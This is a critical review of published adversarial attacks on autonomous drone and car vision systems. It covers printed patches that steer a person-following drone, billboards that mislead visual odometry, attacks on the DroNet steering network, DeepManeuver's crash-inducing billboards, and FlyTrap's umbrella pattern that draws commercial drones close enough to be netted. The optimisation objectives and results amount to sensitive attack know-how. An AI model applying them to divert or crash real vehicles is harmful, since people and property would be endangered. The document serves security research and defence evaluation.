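The workshop paper used the 4,028 images of Palossi's test set. For the flight study, the team added 2,116 images from flights in its own laboratory to make the patches less sensitive to a change of surroundings. Both times, the team computed the patches on 90% of the images and measured the loss on the other 10%. The held-out images came from the same collections, so they test the patches on new pictures but not in new rooms, where domain shift can make a patch less effective.

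The main comparisons used two chosen poses, both one metre ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. Because these poses are two metres apart, a network that gave the same output wherever the patch appeared would be off by at least one metre on average. The losses are very small by comparison. In the workshop paper, the team also varied the picture from which the computation started, and ran the computation ten times for each picture. The table shows the best method for each starting picture.

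| Starting picture | Best method | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | Hybrid | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Face 2 | Split | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Face 3 | Split | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Random noise | Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| White | Joint | 0.099 | 0.065 |

A loss of 0.024 means, by the published formula, that the network's output was on average no more than 2.4 cm from the chosen pose. PULP-Frontnet's errors for real people are around 20 cm in distance and sideways offset. These figures are compatible because real people differ in height, hair and posture, while the patch is the same in every image and the network only has to respond to it consistently.

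Control weakened as the number of target poses grew. The team tested up to ten, and the attack worked best with at most four. Nine of the ten poses were one metre ahead, at every combination of three sideways offsets and three heights (−1, 0 and 1 m for each), and the tenth was two metres straight ahead. The loss rose when the poses included people more than half a metre above or below the camera. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such poses in PULP-Frontnet's training data; a person one metre above the camera is far outside the usual range.

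Part of the increase may have arisen simply because one patch had to serve every chosen pose, so each added pose forced a further compromise. In the flight study, using three patches instead of one greatly reduced the loss per pose, but using five reduced it only slightly further. The team concluded that a single carrier drone would be enough in most cases, assuming it can carry up to four patches. The loss still varied widely between poses, which suggests that some are harder to produce than others.

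Negative sideways offsets were also harder to produce. The team attributes this to people in the stored images standing mostly on the positive side. The effect cannot be quite the same as with height, because random mirroring balanced the two sides during training. The real person remains visible in the patched image and may still affect the estimate, though less than the patch does. Moving the estimate to the opposite side would then take a larger change than keeping it on the same side.

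### Does the patch imitate a person?

Both papers introduce the attack as a consequence of how networks behave on images outside their training domain. An image containing an optimised patch is certainly unlikely under the training distribution, but this explains only why the network might be wrong, not why its output moves to whichever pose the attacker chose. Kang and colleagues found that on many unfamiliar images, networks instead drift towards one typical output.

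A better explanation may be that the patch contains features the network learned to associate with people. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so a pattern that produces head-like features on the left can produce similar features on the right. The last layer has separate weights for each location, so it can turn these features into a different sideways offset depending on where they appear, and moving the patch would move the person's estimated position.

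Several results from the workshop paper fit this account. An unoptimised picture of a person already shifted the network's estimates when the team pasted it in at the optimised placement. Starting the optimisation from a face gave the lowest loss. Heights that were rare in training were also hard to produce, as one would expect if the patch relies on combinations of features that the network learned from its training images.

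The results with faces varied, and only face 1 was clearly better than random noise. Face 2 ended at 0.052, essentially the same as noise at 0.053. White did much worse than any face, but noise is a fairer comparison. Every pixel of a white picture is at its upper limit, so the computation can only darken it, and the picture has no edges to build on. According to Hanfeld and colleagues, the final patches don't look like people.

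If pose networks rely on patterns that people don't notice, as Ilyas and colleagues found classifiers do, an unrecognisable patch can still contain person features. But the patch could also exploit a quirk of PULP-Frontnet's weights. Testing it on a pose network with a different design and different training images would help to decide between these explanations. The team attacked only PULP-Frontnet, so its results also provide little evidence about black-box attacks.

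The height results might instead occur because a small patch cannot change the last layer's inputs enough to produce an extreme height. Either way, the attacker's choice of false poses is limited, and the most reliable ones are poses that the network already gives for real people. A check that rejects implausible poses would therefore miss the attack when it works best.

### The quantised network

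A patch computed on the full-precision network might fail on the quantised version that runs on the drone. Hanfeld and colleagues tested this by computing patches on each version and measuring the loss of every patch on the quantised one. Each computation started from an image of a face and produced a single patch. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Patch computed on full-precision network | Patch computed on quantised network |
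|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 (0.286) | 0.162 (0.066) |
| Joint | 0.052 (0.004) | 0.046 (0.024) |
| Split | 0.192 (0.138) | 0.048 (0.012) |
| Hybrid | 0.053 (0.039) | 0.051 (0.015) |

Computing the patch on the wrong version multiplied the loss by about two and a half with fixed placement and by four with the split method. The standard deviations were large in both cases. With the joint method, the loss differed by only 0.006, which is small compared with the variation between results, and the difference was even smaller with the hybrid method.

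Quantisation therefore gives little protection. It makes some patches less effective, but an attacker can avoid most of that reduction by using the joint or hybrid method, even without the quantised parameters, which are public in this case.

The team loaded the quantised network's stored values into a floating-point model on an ordinary computer, so this test captures the effect of rounding the parameters more reliably than the effect of rounding between layers on the chip. The two versions are also nearly the same network, so a patch that works on both might still fail on a network that someone else trained from scratch.

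### The flights

For the flights, the team computed two patches for five chosen poses, printed them and mounted them on the carrier. The team wanted the victim to follow a smooth path that stayed within half a metre to either side of a central point, at a constant height and distance ahead. It measured the victim's distance from this path in three situations.

| In the flight space with the victim | Mean error to the attacker's path (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
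|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Carrier only | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Person and carrier | 0.34 | 0.22 |

In the flight with only a person, nothing drew the victim towards the attacker's path, so the error of 0.57 m is the baseline. With only the carrier, the error was 0.10 m (18%) lower. The standard deviations describe how much the error varied, not the uncertainty in its mean, and the paper does not state the number of flights, so it is unclear how often a difference of 0.10 m would occur by chance.

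The error was lowest with both the person and the carrier present. Adding the person reduced it from 0.47 to 0.34 m, but it should have stayed the same or risen if the patch alone had controlled the victim. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that in the second half of this experiment the person drew the victim away from the carrier and happened to lead it closer to the attacker's path. The lower error is therefore partly the result of the victim following the person, which the attack was supposed to prevent.

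The baseline has the same problem, because the victim's distance from the attacker's path depends on where the person walks. A different route could have produced a baseline well above or below 0.57 m. For a cleaner comparison, the person would have to walk the same route with and without the carrier, ideally a route that leads away from the attacker's path.

The path is also short compared with the errors. A drone that hovered motionless at its centre would never be more than 0.5 m from the position the attacker wanted. Its average error would be 0.5 × 2/π, or about 0.32 m, if that position followed a sine wave, and 0.25 m if it moved at a constant speed from one end of the path to the other. Both figures are below the 0.34 m of the best flight, so the mean error alone cannot distinguish a drone that follows the attacker's path from one that stays near its middle. The comparison does not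 show that the patch had no effect, because the real flights may also include errors in distance and height, which this ideal drone would not have.

The team attributes the high errors overall to drag from the patch, which kept the carrier from moving fast. If the carrier was late, the patch appeared in the wrong part of the picture, and the victim may have responded correctly to a badly placed patch. The network may also have responded less precisely to a printed patch than to one pasted into an image. The victim's own control adds some error too, as it did in Palossi's flights with motion capture. Comparing the network's outputs during the flight with the chosen poses would separate the effect of the patch from the delays of the two aircraft, but the team reports only the victim's distance from the path.

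The team also describes no flights in which the carrier drone held a blank sheet, random noise or an ordinary photograph of a face. Any of these might have moved the victim drone, because PULP-Frontnet returns a pose for every image. In the workshop paper, the unoptimised picture of a person had already shifted the network's estimates. Without such flights, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the optimisation.

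### How much control the attacker had

Hanfeld and colleagues wrote in the workshop paper that their attack would ultimately give "full control over the motions of the victim multirotor". The claim of full control appears again in the flight study, but three years later the evidence still supports it only in part.

On stored images, the attacker could bring the network's output within centimetres of a few chosen poses and switch it between left and right by moving one patch. This control weakened with more poses and with unusual heights, and it did not include yaw. The images were also fixed, whereas in a closed loop they would change in response to the network's output.

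In flight, the team tried to steer the victim along only one axis, within a strip one metre wide. Hanfeld and colleagues had named full control in all three directions as a goal for future work on their 2022 poster. The victim also went back to responding to the person for part of the experiment. The team's report that the patch distracted the victim from the person is credible for some of its flights, but the published errors do not establish that the attacker could steer the victim along a chosen path.

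A small set of poses also limits how precisely an attacker can steer the victim. Suppose the patch can place the person straight ahead or one metre to either side, and the victim moves sideways by the same amount. If the victim needs to move 0.3 m to the left, the policy would keep it in place, because zero is closer to 0.3 m than a full metre is. It would choose the left-hand pose only when the victim had to move more than half a metre. The paper does not list the five poses used in flight, so their spacing may not have limited the experiments, but it matters on a path that extends only half a metre to each side.

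Some harmful attacks need much less than full control, only one chosen pose and no precise path. While the carrier keeps the patch in the same part of the picture, the network keeps returning roughly the same relative pose, however far the victim has flown. The person never seems to get closer, so the victim keeps moving, as it would if the network's output had become constant. At the 1 m/s speed limit in Palossi's software, this could take the victim up to 10 m away from the person in ten seconds. But the carrier would have to keep up with the victim, and drag already slowed the carrier on a path one metre wide.

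### Defences and later work

Neither study tests a defence, but the way the attack works suggests that some existing parts of a person-following drone would protect little against it. A Kalman filter with a fixed covariance follows a steady false pose, as it does any lasting offset. Comparing successive estimates with the drone's own movement, as Cereda and colleagues did for retraining, would not necessarily reveal the attack either, because a mismatch could also mean that the person moved.

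A depth sensor like the one Crupi and colleagues added would provide more independent evidence. If the network places a person two metres away and the sensor measures an object at 0.8 m in the same direction, one of them is wrong. An attacker could choose false poses that match the carrier's real distance, but this would further limit the poses available. Crupi's team did not test its network against patches, and a network that combines both inputs might still give too much weight to the camera.

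Later studies of road vehicles have changed how the attacker presents the patch. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2024) mounted a screen on a moving vehicle to display patches to another vehicle. A screen can change the patch without the vehicle carrying the screen having to turn. Their patches cause object detectors to misclassify objects such as traffic signs, so the study does not test whether an attacker can choose the pose that a network estimates.

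*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack on self-driving cars that is closer to the drone experiments. The attacker observes how the car responds to each patch and selects the next one accordingly. This addresses a weakness of the drone policy, which assumes that every patch produces exactly the intended pose. If a patch turns the car less than expected, the attacker can compensate with the next. The researchers report a high success rate in diverting cars from their routes and stopping them at places the attacker had chosen. A car on a road has fewer ways to move than a drone in open space, so it is unclear how well the same approach would work in the air.

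Pia Hanfeld, who now works at the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, has also continued this line of research. Her BIFOLD page lists *Controlling Autonomous Vehicles using Continuous Adversarial Patches*, a paper with Erik Imgrund, Wolfgang Hönig and others dated 15 November 2026.

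## Printed images fixed in the scene: visual odometry and steering networks

A pattern on a wall or billboard is in view only while a drone flies past, and each image shows it at a different size and angle. Its effect depends on how the errors it causes in successive images add up, either in the drone's estimate of its position (in visual odometry) or in its actual path (with a network that steers directly).

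### How small motion errors accumulate

*Visual odometry* estimates a camera's own motion from successive images. A learned version takes two neighbouring images and outputs the movement between them as three numbers for translation and three for rotation. The software combines these movements to estimate the camera's position relative to its starting point, so an error in one movement affects every later position estimate. A network that estimates the camera's pose in a known building treats each image separately, so a bad estimate need not affect the next one.

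Suppose a drone flies straight ahead and moves 10 cm between frames, covering 10 m in 100 frames. If each estimated movement is 1 cm too long or too short at random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total error is √100 × 1 cm = 10 cm. If every estimate is 1 cm too long, the total error is 1 m. Errors in rotation grow faster, because a wrong heading puts every later estimated movement in the wrong direction.

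| Error in each frame | Frames | Typical position error, random signs (m) | Position error, constant sign (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm of distance | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 cm of distance | 200 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 degrees of turn | 100 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 degrees of turn | 200 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The average error per frame is the same in both columns, so it is a poor measure of drift. A fixed pattern may stay in view for dozens of consecutive frames, and if it shifts every estimate in the same direction, even small errors add up.

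### A patterned billboard and a simulated drone

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues computed such patterns in a white-box attack on TartanVO, a learned odometry network (*Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, 2022). *HyVGGT-VO* (2026) describes TartanVO as regressing motion directly from *optical flow*, the apparent movement of each pixel between two images, after training on a very large synthetic dataset. The team gave TartanVO the true length of each movement, reasoning that a drone can usually estimate this from its speed. The pattern could therefore affect the estimated direction and rotation, but not the distance of each step.

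The objective measures the error at the end of a sequence of *L* movements:

deviation = ‖position(*M̂*₁*M̂*₂…*M̂*_L) − position(*M*₁*M*₂…*M*_L)‖

Each *M* is a matrix that holds one movement's rotation and translation, and the hats mark the network's estimates. Multiplying the matrices chains the movements together. The computation searches for the pattern that makes the deviation as large as possible. This objective rewards errors that add up across frames, whereas scoring each frame separately would also reward an error of 5 cm to the left followed by one of 5 cm to the right, even though the two cancel.

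In practice, the team used two smoother versions. One sums the deviation at every point along the path, measured from the start. The other averages the deviation over stretches of each length, starting anywhere on the path. The first produced the largest deviations on the paths used in the computation, but the second worked better on new paths. The researchers expected this because the second also draws on stretches that matter little for the full path but may resemble parts of other paths. Both versions score whole sequences, and the team did not test a frame-by-frame objective, so its results cannot show how much of the effect comes from scoring sequences.

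For the simulated experiments, the team rendered a city scene and put the pattern on a 30 m square billboard on the side of a building. The team then generated 100 paths from ten starting positions about 50 m away. Each path was nearly 10 m long and took two seconds, and the billboard filled 22% of the image on average. The baseline was the same billboard in plain black. The table gives the deviation as a percentage of the distance travelled, with the black-billboard values calculated from the published ratios.

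| Images and pattern | Distance (m) | Black board | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, separate pattern for each path | 10 | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one pattern for all paths | 10 | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, one pattern, new paths | 10 | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated, one pattern, closed loop | 45 | 63% | 71% |
| Real, separate pattern for each path | 1.56 | 15% | 34% |
| Real, one pattern for all paths | 1.56 | 15% | 22% |
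| Real, one pattern, new paths | 1.56 | 15% | 19% |

A deviation of 61% is as large as the error odometry would make if it estimated every step length correctly but turned a straight path by 35 degrees at the start. The deviation with the black board corresponds to a turn of 15 degrees. The "new paths" started from positions left out of the computation, but they approached the same board in the same scene, so the test doesn't show what would happen on another street.

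The comparison with unoptimised images is one of the study's strengths. A white board, random patterns and the optimised pattern with its pixels shuffled all caused slightly less deviation than the black board. The shuffled version has the same colours as the original, so the optimised pattern's effect must come from the arrangement of its pixels.

The effect weakened quickly as the board shrank. On new paths, a 22.5 m square that filled 10% of the image caused a deviation of 48%. An 18.75 m square, still about as tall as a six-storey building, filled 7.5% of the image and caused a deviation of 31%, only 1.2 times as much as the black board.

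The result is much weaker in the closed-loop test, where the simulated drone steered towards a target near the board and used the odometry to estimate its position. After 45 m, the deviation was about 32 m with the best pattern and 28 m with the black board, so the odometry was already useless for navigation without an attack. Part of this high baseline may be due to the plain black board, which can fill the whole picture near the end of such a flight and has almost nothing to track. The patterns came from the 10 m paths and were not adjusted for the longer flights.

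For the tests on real images, Nemcovsky and colleagues recorded 48 short flights of a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, towards a screen 7.2 m away, while a motion-capture system measured its true movement. Judging by the published method, software then inserted the pattern into the recorded frames with the right perspective and brightness. The drone did not fly on estimates altered by a printed pattern. On new paths, the pattern raised the deviation from 23 to 30 cm. The researchers attribute the smaller effect partly to the screen filling only 9% of the image.

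They conclude that a patch could push an autonomous system onto a collision course. However, their objective is untargeted, so it rewards a deviation into open air as much as one towards a wall. They measured the size of the deviation and did not count collisions.

### DroNet: steering without a pose

DroNet is a navigation network that outputs a steering angle and a collision probability instead of a pose. It does not keep a running sum of movements. If it steers the drone wrongly, the next image shows the view from the drone's new position, and a correct output can then bring the drone back.

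Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, attacked DroNet one image at a time. The attacker knows the network's parameters and alters the digital images as they travel over Wi-Fi, without printing anything. The team computed the attacks on images from DroNet's public datasets rather than in flight. Marcello (2025) reproduces the paper's main results in slides with the same title.

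The size of an error combines both outputs:

change of output = √(steering change² + collision-probability change²)

One attack maximizes this change within a limit on the pixel changes. Another looks for the smallest pixel changes that move the output by at least a threshold *τ*. A targeted attack usually aims at a chosen output, but Tian's team uses the term for the second attack, which sets only a minimum size for the error. The table gives the second attack's success rate before and after *adversarial training*, which means retraining the network on attacked images.

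| Threshold *τ* | Average pixel change relative to the image | Success, original network | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 89.2% | 81.3% |

Marcello describes the changes as imperceptible, which seems overstated for the larger thresholds. In an image of medium brightness, a relative change of 10.9% corresponds to about 14 grey levels per pixel, and a careful viewer might see it as grain. The threshold attack took 7.4 seconds per image on a workstation with four graphics cards. The faster attack took 0.1 seconds, still too long for live video at 30 images a second.

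An attack can have a high success rate without changing the flight in a way that helps the attacker, because success is measured only by the change in the network's output. Suppose the flight software slows the drone as the collision probability rises. With *τ* = 0.5, an attack succeeds if it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 in an empty corridor, which only slows the drone. It also succeeds if it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 in front of a wall, which could cause a crash, or if it changes the steering output by 0.5 in either direction. The objective does not require the steering errors on successive images to have the same direction, and alternating errors would make the drone weave about its original course. A needless stop may be enough for an attacker who only wants to halt a delivery, but steering the drone to a chosen place requires errors in the right direction for long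 enough.

Adversarial training gave little protection. The team also tried *defensive distillation*, in which a second network of the same design learns to reproduce the first network's outputs and some of its internal values. The aim is a smoother function that reacts less to small changes in its input. At *τ* = 0.25, the best version reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 61.2%, but with other weightings of the internal values the rate was between 73.5 and 99.9%.

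Training took 16.5 hours with attacked images and 8.5 hours with distillation, compared with 4.1 hours for ordinary training. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes adversarial training as too computationally demanding for small drones. But developers can train on a workstation before the drone flies, so the small benefit in Tian's tests looks like a more serious problem than the computation required.

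### DeepManeuver: when the vehicle's movement changes the views

von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, included the vehicle's movement in the search for a pattern. They designed the method to generate test images for self-driving systems. Their experiments used a simulated car, and they mention drones only as a possible application. The car drove in BeamNG, a driving simulator. DAVE2, a steering network with an architecture from Nvidia, turned the camera image into a steering command 15 times a second. The team trained it on 82,193 images, and the attack surface was a billboard beside the road.

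The researchers give two reasons why a single wrong output seldom diverts a vehicle: the steering can change only so fast, and the outputs for the next images soon replace the wrong one. Their figures allow a rough comparison between a large error on one frame and a small sustained error. At 40 km/h, full steering turns this car by about 30 degrees per second. One frame of full left steering lasts a fifteenth of a second and turns the car by 2 degrees. If nothing corrects the heading for the rest of a two-second period, the car ends up about 0.8 m to the left. One tenth of full steering, held for all 30 frames, moves it 1.2 m. The sustained error moves the car farther even though its peak is a tenth as large. This assumes that the steering responds at once and in proportion to the command. Real steering takes time to reach full lock, which would further reduce the effect of the single-frame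 error.

A network that drives well would steer a diverted car back on course, so a lasting diversion requires a pattern that still works after the car starts to drift. DeepBillboard, an earlier method, computes its pattern from images recorded on a normal drive. As the pattern pushes the car further from that route, the camera's views look less like the recorded images and the pattern loses its effect.

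DeepManeuver alternates between simulation and optimisation. After each simulated step, it adds the car's new view to the sequence and adjusts the pattern to minimise

loss = error(steering now, target steering) + Σ error(steering at each earlier view, steering the car carried out there)

The sum has to cover all the earlier views because the same pattern stays on the billboard throughout. A change that helps at the tenth view might cancel the push at the third, and the car would then never reach the position of the tenth view. The loss also uses the car's actual steering, which its physical limits may have reduced, rather than the network's raw output.

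von Stein and colleagues compared the method with their own reimplementation of DeepBillboard, because the published code did not run, and with an improved version called DBB+. DBB+ adds random image noise and a second recording of the normal drive. The goal was to make the car crash or leave the road. For each road, direction and pattern resolution, the team generated 50 billboards per method and drove past each one ten times. The table shows success rates averaged over three resolutions, from 5×5 to 15×15 squares.

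| Road and intended turn | DeepBillboard | DBB+ | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Straight, right | 99.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Right-hand curve, left | 8.9% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Right-hand curve, right | 22.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Left-hand curve, left | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Left-hand curve, right | 25.3% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 38.3% | 46.9% |

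DeepManeuver outperforms DeepBillboard by 20.7 percentage points. More than half of the gap disappears when DeepBillboard receives the same noise and extra recording, so following the car's changing state accounts for about 8.6 points. The difference between left and right is larger than either figure. The training track had five right-hand curves and one left-hand curve, and the researchers suspect that the network overfitted to right turns. Outputs that were rare in training seem harder to bring about, as with the heights that Hanfeld's patches could hardly produce.

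The results for the straight road also show that an average steering error can be misleading. The steering command runs from −1 to 1. When the team aimed for a left turn with 10×10 squares, DeepBillboard shifted the command to the left by 0.013 on average and never made the car leave the road. DeepManeuver shifted it to the right by 0.017 on average, but succeeded in 30.4% of the runs. Most of its failed runs drifted slightly to the right, which helps explain why the average shift was in that direction.

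DeepBillboard caused an average steering error of 8.8 degrees in its original evaluation, but that evaluation used recorded drives. The car did not act on the network's wrong output, so it stayed on the route for which the pattern was made.

DeepManeuver gained finer control by designing patterns to meet several successive goals. In tests of 25 billboards with ten runs each, it made the car hit the billboard in nearly all runs, cut a corner in 68.4% and change lanes in at least 52%. A run succeeded if the car passed within 1 m of every chosen point. With a tolerance of 2 m, the lane-change rate rose above 85%. Hitting the billboard was the most successful manoeuvre, yet its average steering error was low because the car had to drive almost normally until the last moment.

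These rates depend heavily on the set-up. For the left turn on the straight road, success ranged from 1.4% to 45.4% depending on how much random noise was used during optimisation. Success was 31.4% when the computation started 28 m from the billboard and 5.4% when it started at 20 m. The longer stretch also increased computing time to 405 seconds per pattern, compared with 53 for DeepBillboard. The researchers expect weaker results against a better steering network than theirs. For drones, the study is mainly evidence about the testing method, since a drone can also climb, sink and move sideways.

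### Newer odometry, inertial sensors and flights

Current learned systems often calculate motion differently from TartanVO. According to *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026), DROID-SLAM and the lighter DPVO both use a recurrent network to estimate optical flow. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping, which includes odometry. DROID-SLAM finishes with *bundle adjustment*, which adjusts the camera poses and 3D points together to best fit the image measurements. A pattern that causes contradictory flow might affect such a system less, because the calculation can give that flow less weight. A large pattern that causes consistent false flow could still mislead the system.

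Many SLAM systems also correct drift by *loop closure*, which removes the accumulated error when the camera returns to a known place. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ikram and others in which a simple, highly textured patch at chosen places caused false loop closures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, designed an unobtrusive patch to attack visual SLAM. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacked a learned feature detector within a SLAM system without using the detector's parameters.

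An attacker with a projector can also change the image over time. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, projected moving images to make ORB-SLAM3 estimate false motion. They report severe localisation errors in simulations and in tests with a real camera, and such errors can make a drone leave its intended path. ORB-SLAM3 tracks hand-designed image features instead of regressing a pose with a network, so replacing the network with a geometric method does not by itself remove the problem.

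*Visual-inertial odometry* combines the camera with a gyroscope, which measures turning, and an accelerometer, which measures changes in velocity. If a pattern makes the camera-based estimate turn by 35 degrees in two seconds while the drone flies straight, the gyroscope should expose the error. Slow errors in velocity are harder to catch. A velocity error that grows by 0.01 m/s every second reaches 0.1 m/s after ten seconds, and by then the position is wrong by 0.5 m. A tilt estimate that is wrong by only 0.06 degrees produces the same apparent acceleration, because a small part of gravity is then mistaken for forward acceleration. *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Saha, Absur and Debroy, 2025) is about slow errors of this kind.

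Inertial sensors offer less protection to a steering network such as DroNet. A drone that follows a false steering command does turn, so the gyroscope's measurement agrees with the command. Interference can also come from outside the image. *Banshee* (2026) reports physical experiments in which sound disrupted the visual tracking of a drone with a stabilised camera mount.

Visual-inertial odometry also drifts without an attacker. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado et al., 2026) studied drones that inspect places with repetitive or nearly featureless surfaces. When the software detects that the camera has too little to track, the drone drops markers on the ground or marks the wall by touching it. In 900 simulated runs, the odometry estimate diverged less often when the drone flew more slowly and when it added marks. In a real corridor, the full method reduced the position error by about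 35%, with five flights for each configuration. The odometry triggered the marking in these flights, but motion capture controlled the drone's path, so a bad position estimate could not send it off course.

For accidental failures, *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) provides a common way to measure how much fog, darkness, lens damage or video compression a visual SLAM system tolerates before it fails. The experiments by Ebine and D'Angelo add evidence on drift from real cameras and real flights, but neither tested a real drone flying on odometry that an attacker had misled. *FlyTrap* tested an attack on consumer drones in flight, but the attack targeted their tracking of a person rather than their odometry.

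## Commercial person-following drones and a patterned umbrella

The patches in the earlier experiments worked on research networks whose parameters the attacker knew. *FlyTrap* tested whether a printed pattern also affects commercial drones. Shaoyuan Xie, Qi Alfred Chen and seven colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego in February 2026. They printed an adversarial patch on an umbrella and tested whether a drone following the person behind it would fly closer. They call this a *distance-pulling attack*. If the drone comes close enough, someone can catch it with a net or knock it down. Earlier attacks on tracking mostly made the drone lose its target, which the operator could then select again.

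### Distance from the size of a box

These drones use a *single-object tracker*. The operator draws a box around a person on the controller's screen, and the network uses that part of the picture as a template. In each later image, it proposes several boxes that might contain the same person, each with a centre, a width, a height and a confidence score. The software uses the box with the highest score. The drone then turns and moves to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size. The team describes this as the most widely used way to control distance in current systems.

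In a simple pinhole camera, an object of height *s* at distance *d* has a height in the image of

*p* = *f*·*s*/*d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a person 1.75 m tall appears 175 pixels tall from 10 m away and 87.5 pixels tall from 20 m. A box half as tall therefore implies twice the distance, and the drone approaches. The software needs neither the focal length nor the person's height, because both cancel when it compares the present box with the first one:

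estimated distance = starting distance × (first box height/present box height)

This rule is correct only while the box covers the same part of the same person. If the person squats and the box becomes half as tall, a drone that relied on the rule alone would approach even if no one were attacking it.

PULP-Frontnet estimates distance directly and may place a child too far away. A box-based tracker avoids that error because it uses the child's own first box as the reference. The operator can also see the box on the screen, and the software can ignore a box with a low confidence score.

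Both designs still rely on a network's interpretation of a single camera image. If a pattern makes the tracker's box smaller, the drone overestimates the distance, even though the distance calculation itself is sound. The confidence score gives little protection, because the team optimised its patterns for a high score as well as a small box.

### Where the drone stops

The team's geometry also predicts how close the drone will come. Let the umbrella be *λ* times as long as the person, and let the tracker's box cover a fraction *r* of the umbrella's length. From a distance *d*, the box is *r*·*f*·*λs*/*d* pixels long. The drone approaches until the box is as long as the first one, which was *f*·*s*/*d*₀ pixels at the starting distance *d*₀. Setting the two equal gives

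*d* = *λ*·*r*·*d*₀

With *λ* = 0.7, *r* = 0.5 and a starting distance of 12 m, the box first shrinks to 35% of its original length, as if the person were 34 m away. The drone then flies forward until the box regains its original length, at 4.2 m from the person.

A constant *r* therefore brings the drone closer but does not by itself cause a collision, because the box still grows as the drone approaches. A pose network that returns a constant distance is more dangerous in this respect, because its output never slows the drone down. To bring a drone from 12 m to 0.5 m, *λr* would have to fall to 0.04, so the box would have to keep shrinking relative to the umbrella during the approach. To achieve this, Xie's team computed some patterns for a series of decreasing distances, much as DeepManeuver accounted for a car's changing views. A drone that starts only 2 m away reaches 0.5 m when *λr* is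 0.25.

### Tests on four open trackers

The team first inserted the patterns digitally into aerial videos. It ran white-box attacks on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older convolutional tracker. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay entirely on the umbrella, covered less than a set fraction of its area and had a confidence score above a set level. The published score averages the success rate over nine settings of each threshold.

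As a baseline, the team put an ordinary photograph of a tracked person on the umbrella. The table gives the scores averaged over the four trackers, using the pattern computed for changing distances.

| Test videos | Photograph | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar person and place | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

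The photograph did fairly well in familiar conditions, and on one version of SiamRPN it outscored the optimised pattern, 37.2% to 35.6%. Optimisation helped most with people and places that the team had not used to compute the pattern. The optimised pattern scored higher in new places than in familiar ones. This suggests that some videos were easier than others, since each row of results covers only six or seven videos.

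The scores are hard to convert into distances because the paper's scoring rule applies the shrink rate to the box's area, while its geometry applies it to the length. The paper states that a shrink rate of 0.5 halves the tracking distance, but a box with half the area still has 71% of the length. For an umbrella as long as the person, the distance would therefore fall to 71% of its original value.

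The patterns transferred poorly between trackers. Those computed for changing distances averaged 4.0% on trackers they weren't made for, while those computed without the series of distances averaged 13.1%. The best of the second group, made for MixFormer, scored 18.2%. It looked roughly like a standing person, which the researchers think helped it transfer. This gives some support to the idea that a patch can work by imitating features that many networks associate with people. The patterns that transferred less well seem to depend more on the details of one tracker.

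### A drone carried by hand

For a physical white-box test, the team built its own quadrotor and ran the four trackers on it. An experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the box had regained its original size. The runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m. The location and the person were the same as in the training videos.

The team tested the patterns computed for changing distances on MixFormer and one version of SiamRPN, and the drone ended within 0.5 m of the umbrella every time. With the other patterns, it came within 6 m in 27 of 28 trials but never within 0.5 m. This result is expected from the geometry if the box covers a roughly constant part of the umbrella.

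The paper's headline success rate of 100% comes from these trials. They confirm that the box stayed small enough for the drone to keep approaching, but the drone was carried, so it did not tilt, overshoot or drift in the wind as it might in flight. The rate is also less impressive for capture, which the team defined as coming within 9 m, the assumed range of a net gun. If the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within that range.

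### Flights with three commercial drones

The most important evidence comes from black-box flights with the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. The team flew each drone ten times without knowing which networks it uses.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
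| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

By the team's criteria, an attacker at 6 m could also project light into a drone's obstacle-sensing cameras, and one at 0.5 m could hit the drone with the umbrella. The table counts distances reached, not captures or collisions. An observer estimated the distances from markers on the ground. In separate demonstrations, the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

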